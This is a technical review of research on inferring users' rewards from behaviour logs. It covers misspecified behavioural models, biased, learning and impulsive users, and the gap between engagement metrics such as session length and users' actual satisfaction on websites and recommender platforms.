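A wrong transition distribution can reverse the order of policies, as Skalse and Abate show with a person walking on a grid. The floor is slippery, so a step to the right lands straight right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. One person gets a reward of 1 for each of these landings, while another gets −1 for landing straight right and 2 for either diagonal. A step to the right is worth 1 on average to both, so they behave identically if their rewards for the other directions also match. An analyst who thinks the floor isn't slippery will value a step to the right at 1 under the first reward function and −1 under the second, and cannot tell from the behaviour which function is correct.

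The ranking on a website's results page may have changed while users were learning what to click. An analyst who uses only today's ranking then has the wrong transition model $T$. The site's owner can avoid this by storing the version each user saw, but users' own beliefs about the system are harder to record.

Skalse and Abate also prove that no continuous behavioural model, including the Boltzmann and causal entropy models, can guarantee a small STARC distance when the observed behaviour contains small errors. For example, an article's inferred weight is +0.01 if 50.25% of users open it and −0.01 if 49.75% do. The behaviour is almost the same, but the STARC distance between the two rewards is 1.

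A user with a weight of 0.01 barely cares about articles and loses almost nothing if the designer gets the sign wrong. Skalse and Abate concede that their basic example involves rewards very close to zero, which may be unlikely. Requiring a minimum reward size doesn't remove the problem, since large rewards can cancel out and leave the user just as indifferent, but the loss to that user is still small.

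The results about $\gamma$ and $T$ are more serious because they also apply to users who care a great deal. However, they depend on extreme rewards, and Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible reward functions might avoid some of their negative results, provided the true one is still included.

### When small errors have small effects

Hong and colleagues had a similar worry but reached a more hopeful conclusion. They measure the error in the behavioural model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between people's actual behaviour and the behaviour the analyst expects, and the error in the reward by the squared distance between the true and inferred weights.

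They first show that even a very small error in the behavioural model can cause a large error in the inferred weights. For any behavioural model, and any log in which people choose from a continuous range of actions, there is a hypothetical person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model and for whom the logged actions are the most likely ones, but the squared error between that person's true weights and the inferred weights is more than half of the largest possible.

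In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and the unknown parameter $\theta$ is near 0 for people who like low numbers and near 1 for people who like high ones. This person likes low numbers, but is a billion times as likely as the model predicts to pick a number in a tiny interval around 1. If the interval is a trillionth of the range, the person still picks from it less than once in a thousand tries, so their behaviour hardly differs from the model. But the log contains only one choice, the number 1, so the analyst infers that $\theta$ is about 1 when it is actually near 0.

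Hong and colleagues call this construction adversarial and think it is unlikely in practice. It starts with a fixed log and defines a hypothetical person to fit it, whereas a real person's way of choosing exists before the log is recorded. If the log held a thousand choices by the same person, nearly all would be ordinary and show the preference for low numbers. The theorem also requires a continuous range of actions, but most interaction logs record choices from a short list.

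Their good news is an upper limit on the average error:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2\big] \le \frac{2}{c}\; \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[D_{KL}\big(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s)\big)\big]$$

Here $\theta^*$ and $\tilde\theta$ are the true and inferred weights, and $\pi^*$ and $\tilde\pi$ are the real and assumed policies for someone with the true weights. The average on the right is over the states people actually visit. Halving the error in the behavioural model halves the limit.

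The number $c$ comes from a condition called strong log-concavity, which requires the logarithm of an action's probability, plotted against the weights, to bend downwards everywhere at a rate of at least $c$. Hong and colleagues give the example of someone who prefers chocolate ice cream to vanilla. Making chocolate more rewarding should never make that person switch to vanilla. Their counterexample is a small grid in which going up is the best move when a reward is below 4 or above 6, but not in between, so someone who goes up could have a very low or a very high reward.

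For the article choice on the help site, the curve's second derivative is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of opening an article. If $p$ is between 10% and 90%, then $c = 0.09$ and the squared error is at most 22 times the divergence. If $p$ can range from 1% to 99%, the multiplier rises to about 200. The bound is therefore weak when nearly everyone might make the same choice.

We can apply the inequality to autoplay, because on a large log the condition has to hold only for the assumed model. With $c$ = 0.09, the inequality guarantees that the article weight stays negative if autoplay opens articles in no more than about one in ten of the sessions where users didn't open one themselves. The sign changes at one in six. At the original rate of one in two, the divergence is 0.18, which allows an error of up to 2.0 in the weight, and the real error is 1.25. The theorem therefore holds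 in this example, but the designer still infers the wrong sign, because autoplay isn't a small error.

Hong and colleagues also derive limits on the divergence for people who misjudge how the system responds or who discount future rewards too steeply. The limits shrink to zero as the bias does, but they are very loose. With four actions, rewards between -1 and 1, and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.89, the limit is 7.3. If $c$ is 0.09, that allows an error of nearly 13 in the weights, although two rewards in this range can't differ by more than 2.

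### Tests on grids, a lander and ten people

The errors in their experiments were much less severe than such limits suggest. One set of tests used three small grids, in which a simulated person could stop at a nearby waypoint for a reward of 1 or risk getting stuck in lava to try for a distant goal worth 3. Each step had a 30% chance of going in an unintended direction. The analyst had to infer the value of the goal.

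Some simulated people underestimated the chance of a wrong step, so they headed for the goal when the waypoint was the better choice. Others were short-sighted and settled for the waypoint. In both cases, small differences between real and assumed behaviour led to small errors in the inferred value, and the errors grew less than proportionally as the differences increased.

The second set used Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The analyst had to infer the pad's horizontal position from 10,000 observed actions. Hong and colleagues simulated players who misjudged the engines' power and players who were still learning the game, with similar results.

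Hong and colleagues then recorded ten real people playing a simpler version of the game. Many players failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate the players' combined play and treated that program as the true human policy. As they mixed more of this policy into a near-optimal model of the player, the inferred position of the pad became steadily more accurate.

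Part of this result was inevitable, since the last model in the series is the human policy itself. The useful finding is that the error didn't suddenly jump before that point. But a researcher improving a model of real users won't approach their true behaviour so directly, and may correct one bias while missing a larger one. All these experiments also inferred a single number with a known range, whereas a designer usually needs several weights, and an error in one can change the others.

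### Why the two groups disagree

The results differ most clearly on the discount factor, $\gamma$. Hong and colleagues prove that the error in the inferred reward disappears as the error in $\gamma$ shrinks to zero, while Skalse and Abate prove that even a tiny error in $\gamma$ can leave a large error in the reward. Both results are correct under their different assumptions.

Hong and colleagues assume that only one set of weights fits the data best and that rewards have an upper limit. They treat whether a log identifies one reward function separately from whether the behavioural model is accurate. Skalse and Abate's examples depend on combining the two issues, because they start with several reward functions that produce the same behaviour, and a small error in $\gamma$ or $T$ then makes the difference between them matter. Skalse and Abate object that the single-best-fit assumption is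 false in most real cases, and that Hong and colleagues leave log-concavity mostly unexamined.

They also object to measuring error by the distance between weights. Doubling every weight counts as a large error even though it doesn't change which design is best, while +0.01 and −0.01 count as almost equal despite their opposite signs. They are right about doubling, but treating +0.01 and −0.01 as almost equal is more sensible than treating them as opposites, because a user with either weight hardly cares about that feature.

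Which result applies depends on how the analyst represents the reward. A reward built from a few weights on well-chosen page features, with sensible limits and plenty of variation in user behaviour, comes close to Hong and colleagues' assumptions. A neural network that can assign any reward to any page is closer to Skalse and Abate's worst case. Neither result covers a redesign. Hong and colleagues can't guarantee good performance after one because some new environments would magnify even small errors in the weights, which is partly why they measure those errors directly.

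*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites both groups for the claim that reward inference can be "highly brittle", but this overlooks Hong and colleagues' main conclusion. It proposes collecting behaviour on tasks whose rewards are already known and learning from these examples how behaviour relates to reward. For instance, a search company could ask people to find a particular shop's opening hours and see how they behave when they succeed or fail. This works only if people behave in much the same way when they do their own searches.

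### When a wrong model is worse than none

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, studied larger and more systematic errors. They started from the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state for a perfectly rational person:

$$V(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\big(r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big)$$

Changing one part of the equation at a time gave them eight kinds of bias:

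| Part | Change | Resulting behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| The maximum | Replace it with a softened maximum | Random slips, as in the Boltzmann model |
| The probabilities $P$ | Raise each to a power and rescale | Too much or too little confidence in one's control over events |
| The probabilities $P$ | Shift them towards good or bad outcomes | Optimism or pessimism |
| The reward $r$ | Compress large rewards and give losses a different weight from gains | Loss aversion |
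| The sum of present and future reward | Give most weight to the larger of the two | Judging an experience by its best moment |
| The discounting | Lower $\gamma$, look only a few steps ahead, or discount hyperbolically | Three forms of short-sightedness |

They simulated people with each bias because real people's reward functions aren't known, so there would be nothing to check the inferred rewards against. The main tests used 20 randomly generated MDPs, each with ten states and two actions. Three states had unknown rewards with four possible values each, giving 64 possible reward functions. For sessions of 3, 15 and 30 steps, they calculated the exact probability of every reward function given the observed behaviour.

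The score was the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the true reward function. An analyst who ignores the behaviour and treats all 64 reward functions as equally likely has a log loss of ln 64 = 4.16. One who becomes confident in the wrong reward function has a higher loss.

When Chan and colleagues analysed the biased behaviour with a standard Boltzmann model, the wrong model harmed reward inference much more than any difference between the biases did. In some cases, ignoring the behaviour and keeping the initial probabilities would have been better. The wrong model also caused serious harm in a driving simulation.

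An analyst who doesn't know about autoplay can be further from the truth after reading the log than before. Suppose the article weight is either −0.41 or +0.41, and the analyst initially considers them equally likely. Without autoplay, 40% of users would open an article if the weight were negative and 60% if it were positive. After 100 sessions with 70 openings, the analyst will consider the positive weight $1.5^{40}$, or about 11 million, times as likely as the negative one. If the true weight is negative and autoplay caused the extra openings, the probability the analyst assigns to the truth has fallen from one half to about 1 in 11 million.

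A rough model of the bias was often enough, and an analyst who knew the type of bias but not its strength often did much better than one who assumed Boltzmann rationality. Even assuming the wrong type of short-sightedness was better than ignoring it. It helped to assume that simulated people discounted too steeply when they actually looked only a few steps ahead, and to assume that they looked only a few steps ahead when they actually discounted too steeply.

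### How biases can reveal more than rational behaviour

Chan and colleagues found that biased people's rewards can be easier to infer than rational people's, if the analyst has the right model of their behaviour. Suppose a full article worth 4 is several clicks away. The user first passes a short summary worth either 1 or 0, and reading the summary or the article ends the session. A rational user goes on to the article in both cases, so the log contains no evidence about the summary's value. A user who looks only one click ahead stops at the summary if it is worth 1, but has no reason to stop if it is worth 0.

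An analyst who knows that the user is short-sighted can therefore learn from this behaviour what the summary is worth, but one who assumes the user looked ahead will wrongly conclude that the summary is worth about as much as the article.

The mathematical measure of this effect is mutual information, the average reduction in uncertainty about the reward function once the analyst has seen the policy:

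$$I(\theta; \pi) = H(\theta) - H(\theta \mid \pi)$$

$H$ is entropy. The mutual information is zero if people with different reward functions all behave in the same way, and it reaches its maximum if every reward function produces a different policy. Chan and colleagues prove that in some simple problems it is zero for perfectly rational people and at its maximum for people who follow the Boltzmann model, because noisy choices also show how strong a preference is.

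In the driving simulation, a car had to merge into a lane between two others. The analyst had to infer which of four reward functions the driver had, which differed in the weight given to keeping a target speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four, so their behaviour provided only 0.004 of the 1.386 units of information needed to identify the right one. Drivers who planned three steps ahead provided 0.696. Those who cared most about speed could be identified because they drove off the road to overtake.

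In the random MDPs, every bias except loss aversion had at least one setting that was more informative than perfect rationality in sessions of 30 steps, and optimism did best. Chan and colleagues picked the best setting for each bias after seeing the results, so the comparison somewhat favours the biases. Many other settings, especially extreme ones, made inference harder.

Researchers have suggested training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot. A search company can't ask this of its users, but many of them probably act that way already. To benefit from their short-sightedness, the company needs a fairly precise model of how they plan, and an ordinary log doesn't show which model is right.

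## Models of users who are uninformed, still learning or impulsive

A company can model how its users plan in two ways. It can specify a few likely errors and use the log to choose among them, or it can try to learn from data how people plan. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) takes the first approach. Its behavioural model covers people who hold false beliefs and people who make a plan and then give in to temptation.

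### False beliefs and temptation

In the main example, Alice sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, which passes a donut shop, and she ends up eating there. Neither goal explains this if we assume she acts optimally. She would have kept walking if she wanted the café, and an identical donut shop was closer to where she started. Beth has similar preferences but takes a longer route to the café that avoids the donut shop.

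The model explains both routes by hyperbolic discounting, which divides a reward $d$ steps away by $1 + kd$. The value of action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$\mathrm{EU}_{s,d}[a] = \frac{U(s,a)}{1+kd} + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{EU}_{s',d+1}[a']\big],$$

where $U$ is the person's utility and $a'$ is the next action they expect to take. Alice and Beth differ only in how they predict $a'$. Alice is naive, which means she expects to compare donuts with the café later exactly as she does now, from a distance. Beth is sophisticated, so she knows that a donut right in front of her will count in full.

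Evans and colleagues treat the person's utilities, beliefs, discount strength $k$ and amount of random noise as unknown, along with whether the person is naive, sophisticated or doesn't discount at all. Bayesian inference assigns a probability to every combination of these, given an observed route.

An abandoned plan can narrow the range of values a user might place on an option. The earlier user preferred a full article while the quick answer was five steps away, but took the answer once it was on the screen. If the answer is worth 1 and $k$ is 1, the first preference means that the article's value $x$ satisfies $x/7 > 1/6$, and the second means that $1 > x/2$, so the article is worth between 1.17 and 2. A model without temptation would have to treat one of the two choices as a random error.

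False beliefs can also explain a person's choices. If Beth's route passes a closed noodle shop, she may have wanted noodles, not known that the shop was closed, and settled for the café. On a website, a user who is 90% sure that a link leads to a page worth 1 expects the same value from clicking as a user who is 45% sure that it leads to a page worth 2. The second user has more to gain from finding the page and so may keep searching longer after a failed click, which may help to tell the two apart.

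Evans and colleagues compared the model with people's judgments of the same routes. They told 120 people that the walker knew the area and had chosen the café before, and these people rated temptation as the most plausible explanation. Another 71 people wrote their own explanations without this information. The model and this second group agreed on the three most likely explanations, and both ranked false beliefs and simple preferences above temptation.

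In the last experiment, a walker chose the donut shop twice and the café once, taking Beth's detour to get there. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the walker preferred the café, while a model that left out temptation inferred a preference for donuts. Of 50 people, 54% chose the café, which only weakly supports the first model. Evans and colleagues give a margin of 7 points, about one standard error for a sample of 50. A 95% margin would be about 14 points, so people may well have been evenly split.

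The walkers were invented, so nobody could check these answers against the truth. Agreement with observers suggests that the model is sensible, but observers can all make the same mistake, and Evans and colleagues say the field needs another standard.

The analyst still has to give the model a list of possible errors and a range of plausible values for each unknown, and these choices affect the answer. For example, the 0.59 rises if the analyst considers high noise less likely to begin with. The choices also supply information that the data can't, as Skalse and Abate proved for people who discount hyperbolically. Finally, the model treats undiscounted utility as the person's real preference, so it counts Alice's donut as a failure to reach the café she wanted, even if she changed her mind and enjoyed it.

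### Learning biases from data

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to avoid assuming in advance which errors people make. Their example is a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. An analyst who assumes hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing. The student probably underestimated how long the paper would take, as people often do, but an analyst can't list every such cause beforehand.

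An analyst can train a neural network to serve as Armstrong and Mindermann's planner, which turns a reward function into a policy. The analyst can then hold the network fixed and adjust the reward until the predicted behaviour matches the observed behaviour.

As Armstrong and Mindermann proved, this can't work without further assumptions. Shah and colleagues first assume that a person plans in the same way on similar tasks. That still allows a person who maximises a reward and one who minimises its opposite to look identical, so they add one of two further assumptions:

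- The analyst knows the reward for some tasks and can learn the person's planning from those.
- The person is close to optimal. The network first learns to imitate an optimal planner on simulated tasks, and the program then adjusts planner and rewards together.

They tested both on 14 × 14 grids with seven rewarded or penalised squares. The simulated people were optimal, naive, sophisticated, short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident, and each kind came with and without Boltzmann noise. The score is the reward that an optimal planner would earn by following the inferred reward function, as a percentage of the maximum. Averaged over the six kinds of people, the results were:

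| Analyst's method | People without noise | People with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes optimal people | 87% | 47% |
| Network that assumes Boltzmann-rational people | 75% | 85% |
| Network that learns planning from tasks with known rewards | 87% | 92% |
| Network that starts from optimal planning and adjusts | 87% | 86% |
| The same network without the optimal start | 3% | 3% |
| Exact calculation that assumes near-optimal people | 96% | 48% |

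The version without the optimal start inferred almost useless rewards, yet on new grids it predicted 72% of an optimal person's actions, compared with 64% for the version with the optimal start. A company therefore can't confirm an inferred reward by checking that the model predicts clicks well.

Shah and colleagues conclude that the benefit of learning people's biases is "dwarfed" by the loss from using an approximate planner. Their table supports this for people whose choices contain no noise, where the exact planner scored 96%. For people with noisy choices, who are more like the users in a real log, the exact planner scored 48% and the learned planners did far better. An exact planner that allowed for noise might have scored higher than all of them, but the comparison doesn't include one.

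The assumption that people plan in the same way across tasks is also strong. Someone may be careful when buying medicine and careless when choosing a film. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), which deals with training language models on human feedback, argues against setting one level of rationality even for a single situation, because some people respond to a misleading question without being misled.

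### Users who are still learning

People may also choose badly because they are new to a system. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study what an analyst can infer from a user's choices, without seeing the rewards, while the user is still finding out what they like.

Their weakest assumption concerns regret, which is the reward a user has missed by not choosing the best option every time:

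$$\text{Regret}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(R^*(a^*) - R^*(a_t)\big)$$

Here $a_t$ is the option chosen at step $t$, $a^*$ is the best option, and $R^*$ is the user's true reward function. A no-regret learner is a user whose average regret per choice falls to zero as the number of choices $T$ grows. Suppose a viewer's favourite kind of film is worth 1 and every other kind is worth 0. If they choose another kind 10 times in the first 100 choices and 100 times in the first 10,000, their average regret falls from 0.1 to 0.01.

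The analyst can find such a user's best option by always guessing the one the user chose last. These guesses are the user's own choices delayed by one step, so if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the analyst's total loss is at most 1 more than the user's regret.

The strength of the user's other preferences is a different matter. Suppose a site offers a quick answer, an article and a video, and one user always picks the answer. Here are two reward functions that fit:

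| | Answer | Article | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user likes all three equally | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| The user likes only the answer | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The user has no regret in either case and produces the same log. The distance between the two reward functions is 0.82, so any estimate must be at least 0.41 away from one of them. More data won't reduce this error. The error matters to the designer because, if the answer were missing, the first user would be happy with a video while the second would get nothing from it.

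The proof shows that the no-regret condition guarantees little. It doesn't show how much a typical newcomer reveals, because the user in this example never learns anything. Someone who tries articles and videos before settling on answers leaves more evidence, but to use it, the analyst needs a model of how people explore.

In *Learning from a Learning User for Optimal Recommendations* (2022), the user scores each recommendation by its estimated utility plus a bonus for exploring. A click on something unfamiliar may therefore reflect curiosity more than expected enjoyment. *Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2021) assumes that users reject a recommendation only when it is clearly worse than the alternatives. The system can still find the best item, but in the worst case it needs a number of interactions proportional to $1/\delta$, where $\delta$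 is the acceptable chance of error. Reducing that chance from 10% to 1% then takes about ten times as many interactions, compared with about twice as many for standard methods that observe the rewards directly.

### Averaging a noisy learner's choices

Abdel Sadek and colleagues infer more from a user who is both learning and noisy. At step $t$, this user has an estimate $\hat R_t$ of their own rewards and chooses option $a$ with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta \hat R_t(a))$. The researchers assume that the user's estimates improve enough that the total error over $T$ steps is at most $f(T)$, where $f$ grows more slowly than $T$.

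The analyst's averaging estimator uses only the share of past choices that went to each option, $p_t(a)$. It finds the rewards that would make a Boltzmann-rational user choose with exactly those shares:

$$R_t(a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\log p_t(a) - \frac{1}{|\mathcal A|}\sum_{a'} \log p_t(a')\Big) + \frac{\sigma}{|\mathcal A|}$$

$|\mathcal A|$ is the number of options, and $\sigma$ is the sum of all the rewards. The analyst must fix this sum because adding the same amount to every reward leaves the choices unchanged. With shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, $\beta = 1$ and $\sigma = 0$, the estimated rewards are 0.48, −0.04 and −0.44.

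The estimator counts the user's early mistakes, but they affect the estimate less as the log grows. Suppose a user picks between an answer and an article at random for 100 sessions, then learns what they like and picks the answer 80% of the time. The true difference in reward is ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. The estimate is 0.62 after 200 sessions, 1.21 after 1,000 and 1.37 after 10,000.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1 - \epsilon$, the largest error in any option's reward at step $t$ is no more than

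$$\frac{2}{\beta\kappa_t}\sqrt{\frac{2\log\big(2|\mathcal A|(T-1)/\epsilon\big)}{t-1}} \;+\; \frac{1}{\kappa_t}\,\frac{f(t-1)}{t-1}.$$

The square-root term accounts for chance variation in the user's choices, and the other term accounts for what the user still had to learn. If $f(t)$ is $\sqrt t$, both terms shrink roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt t$, so the average error goes to zero as long as $\kappa_t$ doesn't become very small.

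$\kappa_t$ is the lowest probability of any option, either in the log or under the user's true preferences. If users choose an option only 1% of the time, the bound is at least 100 times the second fraction. Even with shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, the bound after 10,000 choices is 0.53 + 0.05 = 0.58 for $\beta = 1$ and 95% confidence, which is about as large as the differences the analyst wants to measure. The actual error would probably be much smaller.

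Abdel Sadek and colleagues list finding a Boltzmann learner's best option as an open problem, but this bound implies a weaker guarantee. If every reward estimate is within $e$ of the truth, the option with the highest estimated reward is at most $2e$ worse than the best option. Whether an analyst can avoid the dependence on $\kappa_t$ remains open.

For sessions with several pages, the estimator recovers the value of each action on the current system. Redesigning the system requires the reward of each page, which the estimator does not recover. The analyst must also know $\beta$ and assume that the user's true rewards stay fixed as the user learns.

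Changes in behaviour can be evidence too. Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, assume that an agent makes an action more likely after it pays off:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \alpha\gamma^t R\,\nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here $\theta$ is the list of numbers that determines the agent's policy, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. Suppose that at the start of a session a user is equally likely to click either of two links, and after one click that link's preference score rises by 0.05. With a learning rate of 0.1, the implied reward is 1, because 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.05. With a learning rate of 0.05, it is 2. The method therefore requires a known learning rate, which is plausible for a program but not for a person.

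One session provides little evidence about a policy, so Sivakumar and colleagues group sessions that are close in time and assume that a single policy produced each group. Larger groups reduce chance errors but mix behaviour from before and after the agent learned something. The researchers tested the method only on simple simulated movement tasks.

### Imperfect users with different knowledge

An analyst who doesn't want to model how people err can instead limit how much reward their errors cost them. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* applies this margin of error, described earlier, to several groups of users and keeps only the reward functions that respect every group's limit:

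$$\mathcal R = \bigcap_k \Big\{ r : \max_d \, r \cdot d - r \cdot d_k \le \epsilon_k \Big\}$$

Here $d_k$ lists how often group $k$ takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted, and $\epsilon_k$ is that group's limit. The maximum is over all policies. The rewards are non-negative and sum to 1, which fixes the scale of the limits.

Suppose users can open an answer, an article or a video, and the rewards for the three sum to 1. One group always opens the answer, another always opens the article, and each group's choice is at most 0.2 worse than the best option. Rewards of 0.4 for the answer, 0 for the article and 0.6 for the video fit the first group, which loses only 0.2, but not the second, which would lose 0.6. With both groups in the log, the video's reward can be at most 0.47. Adding a group to the log can therefore rule out reward functions even if none of its members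 behaves optimally.

This works well when people know different things. In one test, simulated walkers crossed a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals that worked as shortcuts. Each walker knew about only one portal. The researchers measured how far the truly best policy fell short of the optimum under the inferred reward, so a perfect result would be 0:

| | One walker | 20 walkers |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible reward set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
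| Maximum entropy IRL | 0.564 | 0.550 |

Maximum entropy IRL hardly improved because it assigns high rewards to common behaviour. Nineteen of the 20 walkers ignored any given portal, so ignoring it looked like the right choice. A similar problem may arise with search users if each knows one useful trick that most others don't.

As with other methods, a reward function that values everything equally fits any behaviour. To choose a single reward function, the researchers pick the one that gives the observed users' behaviour the largest advantage over a policy known to be worse, such as choosing at random. This can be hard to justify if random browsing suits some users well.

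The bigger difficulty is choosing the limits, because limits that are too tight may exclude the true reward function. The researchers suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while checking performance on separate data. But a company would need to know something about its users' satisfaction to judge that performance.

*Adversarial Batch Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper on recommender systems, also allows for imperfect behaviour, but its imperfect demonstrator is the old recommender that produced the log, not the users. The paper treats the recommender as the agent and the items it shows as its actions. Its method learns a reward function and a new recommender together, from old data only, and limits how much the new recommender can change in each update.

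The reward is high for recommendations that are more common in the log than under the new recommender:

$$r(s,a) = \log \frac{d^{D}(s,a)}{d^{\pi}(s,a)}$$

The numerator is the discounted frequency of showing item $a$ in state $s$ in the log, and the denominator is the same frequency under the new recommender. In this form, the reward measures similarity to the old recommender's behaviour, although Liu and colleagues describe rewards as measuring user satisfaction.

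Liu and colleagues tested the method on two sets of shopping data by checking whether the new recommender ranked items that users had clicked or bought near the top. In one dataset, the clicked item was among the recommender's top five suggestions 33.1% of the time, compared with 32.8% for the next best method. It also needed 9.2 passes through the data to reach a set standard, compared with 10.4. These are small improvements in predicting engagement, and they didn't test whether users were more satisfied.

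### Impulsive users

Clicks and purchases can be especially misleading when people do things they would rather not do. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare a platform to a host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips. The host refills the bowl, but the guest may have been hoping someone would take it away.

Their model divides the user into two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and responds only to the item on the screen. System 2 thinks ahead and decides whether to visit the platform at all. Kleinberg and colleagues treat system 2's preferences as the user's real ones. The model has four parameters:

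- $v$ is the average value of an item to system 2 while it is still interested.
- $W$ is what the user could have gained elsewhere in the time that one item takes.
- $q$ is the probability, after each item, that system 2 is still interested.
- $p$ is the probability that an item appeals to system 1, which then goes straight on to the next item.

A session has two phases. System 2 stays interested for $1/(1-q)$ items on average and gains $v - W$ from each. After that it wants to leave, but it can do so only when an item fails to appeal to system 1. This takes another $p/(1-p)$ items on average, and each costs the user $W$. The expected length $T$ and considered utility $S$ of a visit are therefore

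$$\mathbb E[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \mathbb E[S] = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}.$$

If $S$ would be negative, system 2 doesn't visit, and both are zero.

Take $v$ = 1.5, $W$ = 1 and $q$ = 0.8, so that people want to see five items on average. Here is what happens as the platform makes its content harder to put down:

| $p$ | Average session length | Considered utility |
|---|---|---|
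| 0 | 5.0 items | 2.5 |
| 0.50 | 6.0 items | 1.5 |
| 0.67 | 7.0 items | 0.5 |
| 0.71 | 7.5 items | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0 (no visits) | 0 |

The platform could also lengthen sessions from five items to six by holding people's interest for longer. With $p$ at 0 and $q$ at 0.83, the average session is again six items, but its utility is 3.0 instead of 1.5. Average session length doesn't show which of the two changes occurred.

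Inverse reinforcement learning with the usual behavioural model would lead to the same mistake. In sessions of five items, users continue four times and then leave, and in sessions of six they continue five times. An analyst who treats each decision as a separate Boltzmann choice with $\beta$ = 1 would infer that the appeal of continuing had risen from ln 4 = 1.39 to ln 5 = 1.61. When $p$ is 0.5, the whole increase comes from items that users didn't want to see.

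### Why users quit abruptly

A platform that raises $p$ in small steps and tracks session length will see sessions lengthen steadily until the user suddenly stops coming, which in the example happens just above $p$ = 0.71. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when $p$ is the only thing the platform can change, the value that maximises session length leaves the user with a utility of exactly zero. System 2 can't end a session at will, but it can refuse to start one, and this is its best option once it expects negative utility from a visit.

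This explanation assumes that users foresee how long they will stay, as Beth foresees the donuts. A naive user like Alice would expect to leave after five items and so keep coming back, even at $p$ = 0.75, where each visit has a considered utility of −0.5. So the absence of sudden departures doesn't show that users are content.

Appealing to system 1 isn't always harmful, because the same content may also be more enjoyable. If $v = 1.5 + p$ and the other parameters stay the same, considered utility rises from 2.5 at $p = 0$ to 4.0 at $p = 0.55$, then falls, reaching zero at about $p = 0.87$. Sessions keep getting longer as $p$ increases, even while considered utility falls.

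Utility and session length can also diverge without impulsive behaviour. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. Such content raises $q$ and lowers $v$. This example may describe search better than the potato chips do, since a person looking for opening hours is more likely to have trouble finding them than to be tempted to keep browsing.

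The number of recommendations matters too. If each has a 10% chance of appealing to system 1, the chance that at least one does is 27% when the platform shows three and 65% when it shows ten. More choice also helps system 2 find something good, so the best number for the user depends on the content. In most of the cases Kleinberg and colleagues calculated, the number that maximised session length was higher than the best number for the user, but they also found a case where it was lower.

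### What else the platform would need to record

The platform needs evidence beyond session length to tell impulsive use from satisfied use. One option is to ask people how long they had wanted to stay. If they wanted five items and saw six, setting the one extra item equal to $p/(1-p)$ gives a $p$ of 0.5. Reducing regretted time to zero isn't a sensible goal in itself, because it is also zero for people who never visit.

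The platform should count active users as well as measure how long they stay, because people have different alternatives and so quit at different points. In the example, a user whose time is worth 1.2 per item gives up at $p$ = 0.56, while one whose time is worth 1 stays until 0.71. As $p$ rises between those values, the remaining users' sessions get longer, so average session length keeps improving if it leaves out the people who quit.

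The platform can also experiment with its design. Suggesting a break gives system 2 a chance to take over. People who are still interested will probably carry on, while those who stayed only on impulse will leave, so if many leave at the break, $p$ is probably high. Autoplay has the opposite effect, and the platform can compare how much it lengthens sessions for different content. If it greatly increases viewing of celebrity gossip but not of science videos, the gossip is probably harder to stop watching. These conclusions depend on the designer's assumptions about how breaks and autoplay affect users, which the log alone can't confirm.

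Satisfaction surveys could provide more direct evidence, but to see the harm, the platform would have to compare ratings between versions with different values of $p$. With the other values as in the table, raising $p$ from 0 to 0.5 reduced the average utility of a visit from 2.5 to 1.5. Within the $p$ = 0.5 version, sessions of ten items still have a higher average utility (2.6) than sessions of three items (0.5), since most long sessions are long because the user stayed interested. A survey of that version alone would show that people with longer sessions were happier, and the platform might take that as a reason to raise $p$ again.

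## Tests against real behaviour and reported satisfaction

Longer sessions don't always mean happier users, so when researchers test an inferred reward on real people, it matters what they measure. There are three kinds of test:

| Test | What researchers check | What a good result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Whether the model predicts choices it hasn't seen | The model captures patterns in what people do |
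| Use | Whether people use a new version more than the old one | The new version attracts more activity |
| Reported satisfaction | Whether the model agrees with what users say about their experience | The model captures something of how people judge the system |

If a search engine stopped showing opening hours on its results page, people would have to click a link, and they would often search again. A model trained on the new logs might predict those clicks very well, and the engine would record more searches per visit. But people who wanted the hours would be worse off, and would probably say so if asked.

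Only reported satisfaction directly tests whether the inferred reward measures what it is meant to measure. But few people answer surveys, those who do may not be representative, and someone asked a week later may not remember the session well.

### Predicting the next film or video

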